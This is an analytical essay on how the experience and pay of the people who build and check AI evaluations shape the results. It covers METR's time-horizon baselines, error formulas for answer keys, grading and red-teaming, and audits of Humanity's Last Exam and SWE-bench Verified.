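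The contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools and techniques in METR's code. Higher pay might have attracted contractors who knew the tools, but hardly anyone outside METR could have known the code. METR also reviewed recordings of 50 baselines on its ordinary tasks and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic). Some of this is normal in any job, but a specialist who had used the technique recently would have spent less time on it.

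Many baseliners didn't finish their tasks. The 62% success rate in METR's time-horizon paper covers only HCAST, its main set of software tasks. In a broader count that also includes RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded (51%). On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

These failures are weaker evidence about the baseliners' ability than they seem, because METR's pay scheme encouraged people to give up. Leaving aside the prize for the fastest person, the $100 base rate and the $50-an-hour bonus for finishing made a task with a 90% chance of success worth about $145 an hour to someone working at average speed, and a task with a 30% chance worth $115. A baseliner who saw that a task was going badly could therefore expect to earn $30 an hour more by moving to an easier one.

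The scheme suited METR's purpose, which was to record how long successful attempts took rather than to measure how often people succeed. But it makes the baseliners look weak. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, yet their time horizon, calculated as it is for models, would be only about 1.5 hours, which METR considers artificially low.

Baseliners who succeeded may also differ from those who gave up, and the strongest people may have attempted the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, has asked METR for the data needed to test the second possibility.

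### Long tasks without measured times

The longest tasks often have no measured human time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for six of the original 14 (43%), but for only five of the 31 (16%).

For the other 26, METR used estimates. It usually bases such estimates on experts' judgments, the length of similar tasks, or trial runs that don't follow the full baselining rules. Rein gives an example of a hard task that he thinks METR only estimated. The task is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing a short fingerprint of a file. It requires knowing which published attacks might work and how to adapt them. Few programmers could do that, so baseliners for such tasks are hard to find.

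Baselines don't always measure how long a task takes. For RE-Bench, METR gave people eight hours and told them to get the best result they could. It then recorded each task's length as eight hours and set the pass mark for models at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. More experienced baseliners would have raised the pass mark without changing the recorded length.

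*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a conflict of interest in the time estimate for the one task its author contributed. The contributor had to recruit and manage their own tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner completed the task, so the tester's report became METR's main source for its length. The contributor was honest and trusted the tester, but disliked having a financial reason to exaggerate. METR's dataset also had the lengths of the task's two versions the wrong way round, listing the easy one at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

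There is no evidence that anyone inflated the hours. The contributor also found that leaving out the estimated tasks barely changed the trend in time horizons, perhaps because models at the time almost never completed those tasks. That finding is less reassuring now, because as models complete more of the long tasks, errors in those tasks' human times have more effect on the results. By January 2026, METR's set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete, and in May METR added a warning to its public page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' AI research capabilities were getting harder to measure.

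As models improve, evaluators may also need stronger baseliners. When a model beats a baseliner with five years' experience, an evaluator may need one with 15 years' experience to measure how far ahead the model is. That could lead evaluators to seek the people labs pay most.

METR attributes the gaps to cost. One of the time-horizon paper's authors told the HCAST contributor that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining, and more on bounties for new tasks and on the baselining system. The $150,000 alone is over 20 times what SecureBio paid its biologists. The author wished METR had baselines for every task but expected it to change its approach to safety assessment before getting them.

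Longer tasks would cost far more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost upwards of $1 million. Those baselines represent 3,200 hours of successful work, or $320,000 at METR's base rate of $100 an hour. If half of all attempts failed, each after a full 32 hours, base pay would double to $640,000. METR's bonuses for finishing would add $160,000 and its prizes for the fastest person another $160,000, for a total of $960,000.

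In this example, failed attempts cost as much as all the bonuses. For the same $960,000, METR could pay a base rate of $200 to people who always finished. No real baseliner always finishes, but the arithmetic suggests that higher pay for more skilled people could sometimes save an evaluator money. Higher pay would help only if failures came mainly from a lack of skill. If people quit because another task pays better, METR would do better to change its bonuses.

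### Experts in lab-funded tests

OpenAI has reported more senior panels for its own tests. The professionals who wrote tasks for GDPval, its test of professional work, averaged 14 years of experience. They needed at least four years in their occupation and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of how well models answer health questions, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries.

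The table compares GDPval's professionals with four other groups. Mercor's client could be a lab or an evaluator.

| Experts | Experience | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| METR's baseliners | About 5 years on average | Sample task, in the early 2025 posting |
| Developers in METR's second study | Median of 10 years | Record of open-source contributions |
| SecureBio's biologists | PhD or equivalent, at least 1 year of molecular biology or cloning and 2 years of Python | Hired through Upwork |
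| Mercor's machine-learning baseliners | At least 3 years | Top-100 university or leading technology company, then a work trial |
| OpenAI's GDPval professionals | 14 years on average, at least 4 | Interview, background check and quiz |

Average years of experience can be compared only for METR's baseliners, who had five, and GDPval's professionals, who had 14. The gap is weak support for the worry about weaker experts, because the fields differ. Someone can have practised law or nursing for 30 years, while few people have worked that long on the kind of machine learning that METR tests. METR was also looking for the equivalent of a capable new hire.

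Low pay is a poor explanation for the gap. METR paid its baseliners more than Mercor later offered for similar work, and METR's developers had more experience than its baseliners despite being paid less. The comparison between developers and baseliners is imperfect, however, because only the developers were doing their own work.

GDPval may also make the labs' contractors look more experienced than they usually are. OpenAI designed it to compare models with experienced professionals and published the results, so it had a strong reason to choose senior people. The contractors who write ordinary training data may have much less experience, but labs rarely publish anything about them. HealthBench's panel of 262 physicians is large and varied, but those figures don't show how senior the doctors were, and METR and SecureBio have no medical panel to compare with it.

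Mercor's *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks (Train AI Models Part Time!)* counts time in a PhD programme towards the three years it requires, so someone fresh from a doctorate at a top-100 university could qualify without having held a job in the field. A buyer that pays a vendor's price may therefore not get a highly experienced contractor.

### How evaluators find people without matching pay

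METR's sample task is probably its best way to compete with richer buyers. A self-taught programmer who had worked only for small companies could pass it, but Mercor's requirements would exclude her before the work trial. Her best alternative might therefore pay less than an equally skilled graduate of a famous university could earn elsewhere, so METR could get the same skill for less. However, very senior people may not bother to take a test to get 16 hours of work.

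Evaluators can also advertise where people already care about their work. METR listed the baseliner job on a New Zealand site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time and includes many people who worry about risks from AI. Readers who share that worry may accept less than a lab would pay them. Their views matter little when a computer program scores the task, but people who already fear AI might grade more harshly if an evaluator asked them to judge how dangerous a model's answer was.

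Personal contacts are another source of testers. The HCAST contributor had to find a tester without METR's help, which saved METR a search but left it relying on the contributor's judgment of the tester's skill and honesty. METR monitored its ordinary baseliners more closely by recording their screens and audio, and people reviewed the recordings to catch cheating.

METR used its own employees instead of contractors for very short tasks. They timed themselves on 66 tasks of up to 30 seconds each, such as choosing which file probably contains a password, and succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. This works only when the evaluator's staff already have the skill being tested, so a team of programmers couldn't supply the baseline for a virology test.

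An evaluator that is short of time but not money can instead have a vendor recruit the contractors. Mercor's baseliners record their full sessions, fill in questionnaires before and after each task, and get only one attempt at it. These safeguards are reasonable, but the evaluator also has to pay the vendor's share and gives up some control over who attempts the task.

No evaluator appears to have said publicly that it lost contractors to a lab or data vendor because of pay. METR comes closest in its account of its developer study, where it attributes part of the selection effect to a cut it made in its own pay rate, but it doesn't mention a rival employer. The lack of public reports is weak evidence either way, because an evaluator seldom learns why a specialist ignored its job posting and has little reason to disclose that it didn't get the experts it wanted most.

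Mercor's posting shows that a vendor wants some of the same people. It lists earlier work as a machine-learning evaluator, red-teamer or baseliner among the kinds of expertise that qualify an applicant. Experience at METR would therefore help someone applying to Mercor, though METR might still pay more once its bonuses are included.

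## Statistical models: how less experienced experts change a result

If an evaluator ends up with less experienced people, whether its results come out too high or too low depends on the job those people do. Simple formulas show how large these errors can get and whether hiring more people would correct them. The numbers in the examples are invented unless they have a cited source.

### Questions and answer keys

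Suppose a model gives the true answer to a share a of the questions, and the answer key is wrong on a share e of them. Where the key is right, the model earns its normal score. Where the key is wrong, the model gets credit only if it gives the same wrong answer, which happens with chance m. If the model is equally accurate on both groups of questions, then

observed score = a(1 − e) + em

With a = 0.95, e = 0.10 and m = 0.02, the score is 0.855 + 0.002 = 0.857. The model fails 5% of the questions, but the evaluator reports a failure rate of 14%, nearly three times as high.

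In this example, errors in the answer key lower a good model's score. If the test measures a dangerous ability and the evaluator flags models that score at least 90%, this model would not be flagged. A longer test would reduce random error but not the 9-point gap caused by the bad key. Going from 200 questions to 2,000 would cut the standard error from about 2.5 points to 0.8, and the gap would stay the same.

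Wrong keys instead raise the score when the model makes the same mistakes as the key-writer. Suppose 20 of 200 keys are wrong because they repeat a popular textbook's mistakes. The model was also trained on that textbook, so it gives the textbook's answer to 16 of these questions and the true answer to the other four. It gets credit for the 16 wrong answers instead of the four correct ones, which raises its score by six percentage points.

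A second reviewer who catches 70% of the wrong keys would lower e from 10% to 3%, and the score in the first example would recover to 92%. An evaluator with little access to specialists could instead have one check a random sample of the key, then correct the score:

a = (observed score − em) ÷ (1 − e)

If the specialist checks 100 answer keys and finds ten errors, the corrected score is 95%. The estimated error rate has a standard error of three points, so the corrected score could easily be anywhere from 92% to 98%. Even so, a very good chemist might need only a day or two to salvage a test that lower-paid people wrote.

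Checking the answer key can't fix badly chosen questions. Suppose a model scores 95% on textbook questions about an experiment and 30% on questions about what to do when the experiment fails. If an experienced writer splits the test evenly between the two, the model scores 62.5%. A writer who has never done the experiment might devote only a tenth of the test to failures, and the model would then score 88.5% and look much more dangerous. Adding writers with the same background probably wouldn't correct this, because they would also favor textbook questions.

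### Human baselines

METR's time horizon rests on a formula from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time skilled people need for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 50% at zero. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%, which matches the definition of the horizon.

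If the baseliners take k times as long on every task, each t becomes kt. The model's successes and failures haven't changed, so the formula has to produce the same chances as before. It does when the horizon h becomes kh, because log(kh) − log(kt) = log h − log t. If the baseliners take 50% longer, a model with a true horizon of two hours appears to have a three-hour horizon.

Every other model's horizon grows by the same factor, so the trend keeps its slope. The date at which models seem to reach some milestone moves by

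doubling time × log₂ k

A constant error in the baseline matters less when progress is faster. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so with k = 1.5, models appear to reach the milestone about 2.1 months too early. At the 207-day doubling time that METR measured for 2019–2025, the same error would make them appear to reach it four months too early.

The size of k depends on whose speed counts as normal. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to work on METR's own code, and using the maintainers' times would move a milestone back by 8 to 15 months. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the models' results on this code fitted the contractors' times better. For example, one problem that required simple comments in ten files took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93, and no model solved it in 30 attempts.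 The fastest expert is therefore not always the right person to compare models with, so an evaluator has to decide what kind of person is and keep hiring that kind.

Some evaluations compare scores instead of times. If a model scores 60% on a biology test where specialists average 70% and recent graduates average 50%, the evaluator's choice of baseliners determines whether it reports that the model beats human experts.

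### Errors that change with task length

An error that differs between short and long tasks changes the trend. Suppose models' true horizon grows from one hour to 16 hours in 14.4 months, which is four doublings of 3.6 months each. An evaluator times the short tasks with ordinary baseliners but the hardest ones with stronger people, who work twice as fast as ordinary baseliners. It therefore records the 16-hour tasks as 8-hour tasks, sees only three doublings, and reports a doubling time of 4.8 months. If it could find only weaker people for the hardest tasks, who took twice as long as ordinary baseliners, it would see five doublings and report 2.9 months.

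Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of problems from open-source software. Its task lengths are people's estimates of how long an engineer would need. METR timed contractors on six of the tasks. The estimates were mostly too low for the four tasks put at under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. They were about right for the two put at one to four hours, which took between two and three hours.

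Using those estimates, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Errors in the estimates could account for the whole difference. The harder tasks took the contractors four times as long as the easy ones, or two doublings. In the times METR derived from the estimates, they were 31 times as long, or almost five doublings. A gap that large would make progress look about two and a half times as fast, more than the twofold difference METR found. Six tasks are too few to be confident about this.

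Errors in the slope affect long-range forecasts much more than errors in the level. The METR paper extrapolated from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, to estimate when a model could do a month's work. Halving every horizon delayed the estimated date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years.

### Reanalyses of METR's time horizons

In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler tested how much METR's results depend on its baseliners. METR averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler accounted for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and tasks for which METR had only an estimated time.

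A systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of a milestone by about 4.3 months.

This is a severe test. If human times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the spread is one standard deviation, the typical baseliner would have to become as slow as roughly the slowest sixth of METR's attempts. Some of the spread comes from luck rather than skill, so a weaker pool of baseliners would probably cause a smaller error.

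Weak baseliners who finish late make a model look more capable, but those who quit make it look less capable, because only the faster times stay in the data. If a strong programmer finishes a task in four hours and a weaker one gives up after eight, METR records four hours. Had the weaker one carried on and finished in 12, METR's averaging method (the geometric mean) would have given 6.9 hours. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. METR's payment scheme encouraged people to quit, so the effect of quitting may be considerable.

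ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether harder tasks had stronger baseliners, a bias that could change the doubling time. Competition for specialists could cause this bias if an evaluator raises its pay as tasks get harder and attracts better people for the long ones. It could reverse the bias if labs hire those people first and leave the long tasks to weaker baseliners. A pool whose skill stays constant is probably more useful for measuring a trend than one that gets better halfway through.

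Hiring more baseliners reduces random error. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual baseline times fall between about a third of a task's true length and three times that length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall between a quarter and four times. One standard deviation for a single baseliner is a factor of about 2.2. Averaging four people's times cuts this to about 1.5, but if all four are slow for the same reason, the average will still be too long.

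Random errors can also bias the result for the best models. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that METR has overestimated. If a 10-hour task appears in the data as a 20-hour task, a model that completes it gets too much credit, and there are few longer tasks to correct the error. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the human times, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to data without noise. This correction reduced the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the method very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for the leading models.

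Paying for better baseliners may not be the best use of an evaluator's money. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When it added long tasks in January 2026, the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). METR had estimated the human times for most of those tasks. But its ranges leave out errors in human times, so they exaggerate how much precision it gained. ErnestScribbler found that including these errors widens the ranges by 14%, which is modest by comparison.

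Even with perfect baselines, difficulty for AI would not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The doubling time is also a less reliable guide to the future than its stability suggests. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth curves to METR's data about equally well, and the curves give widely different forecasts.

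### Red-teaming

A red-teamer who reports a flaw can usually demonstrate it, so others can reject false alarms, but they have no report to check when the team misses a flaw. Errors in red-teaming therefore mostly make a model look safer than it is.

If n testers work independently and each has a chance p of finding a particular flaw, the chance that they all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an evaluator has $600 for each hour of testing. It could hire two specialists at $300, each with a 40% chance of finding the flaw, or six less experienced testers at $100, each with a 10% chance. The two specialists would miss the flaw 36% of the time (0.6²), and the six less experienced testers would miss it 53% of the time (0.9⁶). To match the specialists, each of the six would need about a 16% chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluator would need to hire ten of them, which would cost $1,000 an hour.

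A clean report from the weaker team still has some value. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the flaw, a clean report from the specialists should lower that to 26%, and one from the six others to 35%. Readers who don't know how good the testers are may mistakenly treat the two reports as equally strong evidence.

The formula overestimates how many flaws a large team will find when some flaws require special knowledge. Suppose half the flaws are easy, and each cheap tester has a 20% chance of finding any one of them, but none of these testers can find the other half. The average chance is still 10%, but six testers now miss 26% of the easy flaws and all of the hard ones, or 63% overall instead of 53%. Adding more such testers could not bring the figure below 50%. The formula can also overestimate what a team of specialists will find. If the two $300 testers trained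 together and try exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing, and they miss the flaw 60% of the time.

### Grading

Mistakes in grading tend to pull scores towards the middle. If a share T of a model's answers deserve to pass, and a grader judges good and bad answers correctly with the same probability g, then

observed pass rate = Tg + (1 − T)(1 − g)

A grader who is 80% accurate lowers a strong model's pass rate from the correct 90% to 74% and raises a weak model's from the correct 10% to 26%.

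Using several graders helps if their mistakes are independent. A majority of three graders, each 80% accurate, is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, about as often as a single grader who is 90% accurate. The single grader is therefore the better choice if she costs less than three times as much per answer as each of the others. A majority of five graders who are each 80% accurate would be right 94.2% of the time.

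This averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all the graders make because they lack the same knowledge. Suppose 15% of the answers contain an error that only someone with laboratory experience would notice, and none of the three graders has any, so they all misgrade those answers. If each is still 80% accurate overall, each must be about 94% accurate on the remaining answers. The majority is then right on 99% of the remaining answers, but on only 84% of the whole set. Adding more graders without laboratory experience can't raise that figure above 85%.

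These shared mistakes also bias the result. The model looks more capable than it is if graders miss a fatal error in a laboratory plan and pass it, and less capable if they don't recognise that an unusual plan would work.

Graders with lower hourly rates may also cost more per solution. In METR's test on its own code, contractors took an average of eight minutes to grade a solution and maintainers took 3.5, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A maintainer could therefore charge about 2.3 times as much per hour for the same cost per solution.

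The contractors' grades were also less consistent, and making up for that takes many people. If a pair of graders correlates at r, the averages of two panels of n graders correlate at

nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.55, the middle of the contractors' range, an evaluator would need panels of seven to match the maintainers' figure of about 0.90. Seven contractors would spend 56 minutes on each solution, 16 times as long as one maintainer. The maintainers knew the code, so an experienced outsider would probably have a smaller advantage. And panels can agree closely and still be wrong, if their members share a gap in knowledge.

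### Direction of error by job

| Job | How less experienced people usually change the result | Can more people of the same kind repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | The model looks more capable if they leave out the practical steps where it fails | Rarely, unless some of them know those steps |
| Checking the answer key | A good model looks less capable, unless it shares the key's mistakes | Yes for careless mistakes, no for shared misconceptions |
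| Setting a human baseline | The model looks more capable if they are slow or score badly, and less capable if the slow ones quit | Yes for random variation, no if they are all slow or quit for the same reason |
| Red-teaming | The model looks safer | Yes for flaws each of them has some chance of finding, no for flaws none of them can recognise |
| Grading open-ended answers | Strong models look weaker and weak models look stronger, while shared mistakes can push either way | Yes if their mistakes are independent and each is right more than half the time, no for shared gaps in knowledge |

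## Controlled comparisons and benchmark audits: how much expertise matters

The formulas for evaluation errors require empirical estimates of quantities such as how often a less experienced person approves a wrong answer. Researchers have estimated some of these by giving the same material to people with different expertise. Most of the studies below compare specialists with laypeople, who probably differ more in expertise than the specialist an evaluator loses and the replacement it hires. An evaluator that loses a virologist to a lab will look for a more junior virologist or a microbiologist before it hires someone with no background in biology.

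### Specialists and outsiders

GPQA (2023), by David Rein (now at METR) and colleagues, is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists who had a PhD in the subject, or were working towards one, answered about 65% correctly. Similarly qualified people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question, while guessing would score 25%. A very good physicist may therefore be of little use for checking a chemistry answer key. AI models passed the specialists' score in 2024, so an outsider with a current model would now do much better, but would be using one model to check another's answers.

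In 2018, researchers claimed that a Chinese-to-English machine translation system had matched human translators, based on ratings from bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual people who had no translation qualifications. The professionals could tell human translations from machine ones, which the crowd workers had failed to do. Crowd workers still supplied about two-thirds of the ratings at the field's main annual competition in 2019. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), fewer than half of those ratings came from workers who had passed quality control.

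*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger comparison on translations from the 2020 competition. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the same passages on the same 0-to-6 scale. The study used 276 crowd workers for English to German and 70 for Chinese to English, with six professionals for each language pair. The table gives their average scores for human and machine translations.

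| Direction | Raters | Human translations | Machine translations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Crowd workers | 5.18 | 5.00 | 0.18 |
| English to German | Professional translators | 4.79 | 3.68 | 1.11 |
| Chinese to English | Crowd workers | 5.06 | 5.01 | 0.05 |
| Chinese to English | Professional translators | 4.32 | 3.98 | 0.34 |

The professionals saw a gap about six times as large as the crowd did. In Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh. The professionals ranked one of the German human translations, a deliberately free paraphrase, above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier to rate. Averaging the workers' ratings does not remove a preference they share.

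The competition's official rankings also differed from the professionals', but this is weaker evidence about expertise because the organizers used different rating methods and their English-to-German raters were researchers and translators. From 2021, the competition's task on automatic metrics took its human scores from professional translators who marked individual errors, as Freitag and colleagues had recommended.

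They also warn that inexperienced raters become less useful as translations improve. A layperson can spot a garbled sentence but may miss a fluent one that means the wrong thing. The same probably applies to evaluating AI models, whose remaining mistakes are increasingly ones that only a specialist would notice.

More recent work on summaries found a similar pattern. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Alpha among experts was 0.80 on whether a summary is consistent with its source, 0.59 on fluency and 0.40 on relevance. Alpha between experts and crowd workers was no higher than 0.25 on any criterion.

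*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares the crowd's median rating with the experts' and gets an alpha of 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. The negative values may exaggerate how poorly the crowd judged the summaries. The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied. Alpha falls when a crowd habitually gives 4 where experts give 5, even if the crowd can tell good summaries from bad.

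Ratings from two AI judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, agreed with the experts' ratings much more closely than the crowd's did on every criterion except fluency. An evaluator that can't afford specialists to grade text would probably choose an AI grader over crowd workers, so the gap between specialists and crowd workers matters less than it did in 2021.

### When specialists disagree

Hiring a specialist doesn't always settle a question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 examples of emotional support from AI models. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing the problem and 0.40 on endorsement, though the last figure has a wide confidence interval (0.04 to 0.64).

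Experts agreed far less about management advice. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) had 16 experts rate a model's advice, and the average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.158. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two panels would each need about 48 such experts for their average ratings to correlate at 0.90. Hiring a more senior expert in place of one of these would mostly replace one opinion with another, so an evaluator would do better to spend the money on more experts or a more precise question.

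An AI judge in the same study correlated at 0.715 with the average of the 16 experts. The paper compares this with the 0.158 between individual experts, but an average is a steadier target than one person's ratings. If every pair of experts correlates at r, one expert's correlation with the average of k others is

r√k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, the result is 0.34. The AI judge still does better than a typical expert, but by less than the paper's comparison suggests.

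### Experts just outside their speciality

An outbid evaluator may have to hire someone who knows the field but not the exact topic. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested something close to this at the Allen Institute for AI. They hired five people through Upwork, at an average of $31 an hour, to judge research reports written by AI systems. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree.

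In one part of the study, four of the five participants judged reports on 20 existing computer science questions in or near their own areas. In another, all five wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them. Hwang and colleagues compared both sets of judgments with an AI judge's scores. The AI judge's overall score agreed with the participants' preferences in 65% of comparisons on the existing questions and 57% on the questions they wrote. Agreement on which passages were relevant was higher for the questions they wrote, at 55%, than for the existing ones, at 43%.

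Hwang and colleagues conclude that depth of expertise has a significant effect, and that the AI judge resembles a general researcher more than a deep specialist. The sample is too small to support much confidence. With 60 comparisons in one part and 75 in the other, the difference between two percentages has a standard error of more than eight points, and the gaps were eight and eleven points. The questions also changed between the two parts, as did one of the AI systems that wrote the reports.

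Four of the five people took part in both, so the difference, if it is real, measures how well a person's knowledge fits the question rather than their seniority. The same is true of METR's grading test, because the maintainers already knew the code. Neither comparison shows whether a chemist with 15 years' experience would catch more errors than one with three.

An evaluator on a tight budget can more easily hire for relevant experience than for seniority. A junior toxicologist who wrote her thesis on one class of chemicals may know more about it than a professor who works on another, and may cost less. The evaluator can ask candidates what work they have done and assign questions to match. This won't help if the only people who have done a procedure are senior and in demand.

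### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Audits of published benchmarks show what happens when experts write hard questions and reviewers have little time to check them. Humanity's Last Exam, which researchers have audited several times, is the best-studied example.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, used its own agent, Crow, and independent experts to audit chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse had a commercial interest in showing that its agent could find such errors, but anyone could check the papers it cited.

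*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature, responds with the exam team's own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. The counting rule therefore explains more than half of the gap between the two audits. The paper also notes that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience, which a reviewer can't find in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

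These are fair points, but they also make the benchmark hard to trust. An outside specialist can't verify an answer that only the person who ran the experiment knows. The 15.4% estimate for the whole exam came from students at leading American universities. They fully solved a sample of questions, then discussed the disputed ones with the organizers and question writers until they reached a consensus. In those discussions, a student may give way too easily to a professor who defends an answer.

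Researchers at Alibaba, the large AI developer behind the Qwen models, then tried to repair the exam with help from outside experts. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. They still marked the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam, as uncertain, in some cases because nobody available had the necessary expertise.

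Many of the 1,143 revisions affected only the written explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score. The published scores allow a better estimate. Correcting a question or its answer can change a model's result, but correcting an explanation cannot. The share of scored questions with a changed question or answer is therefore roughly

gain on the whole test ÷ gain on the changed questions

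GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole test and 38.04 on the changed questions, which implies that 26% of the questions were changed. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results. Some of the changes fixed notation rather than a wrong answer, so the error rate may be somewhat below 26%.

All seven models scored about 8 to 12 points higher on the repaired exam, but their ranking stayed the same. An evaluator can tolerate many errors of this kind if it only needs to rank models, but not if it has to decide whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

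### Weak experts, hurried review or the search for hard questions

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes the people who wrote the exam as mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. But the organizers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. This filter rejected easy questions with correct answer keys but usually accepted questions with wrong keys, because the models' correct answers didn't match the key.

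This filter can turn a small error rate into a large one. If a share e of the attempted questions have wrong keys, all of these defeat the models, and a share s of all attempts pass, then

share of wrong keys after the filter = e ÷ s

The organizers logged about 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed, so s is about 0.19. Writers who were wrong on only 2.9% of attempts could therefore have produced a set in which 15.4% of the surviving questions were wrong. This calculation is rough, because one question could account for several attempts and later review should have removed some of the wrong answer keys. If review halved the odds that a question was wrong, the writers' original error rate would have been about 5%.

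Some of the mistakes also seem to come from question writers trying to be clever. One question was about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it, and how often the second would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than always, because of tiny numerical differences between calculations on the hardware. Zhai and colleagues corrected it to always, since the question was about the method in theory. A writer needs considerable knowledge to make that mistake. FutureHouse criticized another question whose answer was that oganesson was the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Only a handful of oganesson atoms have ever been made, and chemists expect it to be a solid.

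Many such errors got through because review was light. Reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organizers didn't expect them to verify each solution in full, and early instructions excused them from checks that took more than five minutes. At $90 an hour, paying a specialist to spend one hour on each of the 2,500 final questions would have cost $225,000, less than half of the prize fund. The organizers used the prize fund to attract questions, but spending some of it on checking them might have done more good.

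Together, the filter and the light review are enough to explain the errors. Less experienced writers may still have made more of them, but neither audit breaks down errors by the writer's experience.

### Do better-paid benchmarks have fewer errors?

OpenAI had plenty of money when it created SWE-bench Verified, its cleaned-up set of software problems, in 2024. Three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. It later audited 138 of these, which its o3 model had not solved consistently. OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that could reject a working solution. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of all 500.

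The engineers may still have been good at their job. If all 1,199 discarded problems were flawed, the engineers caught about 94% of the flawed ones. One in six of the remaining problems was flawed because so many of the original problems were. More skilled reviewers would have helped, and so would better original problems.

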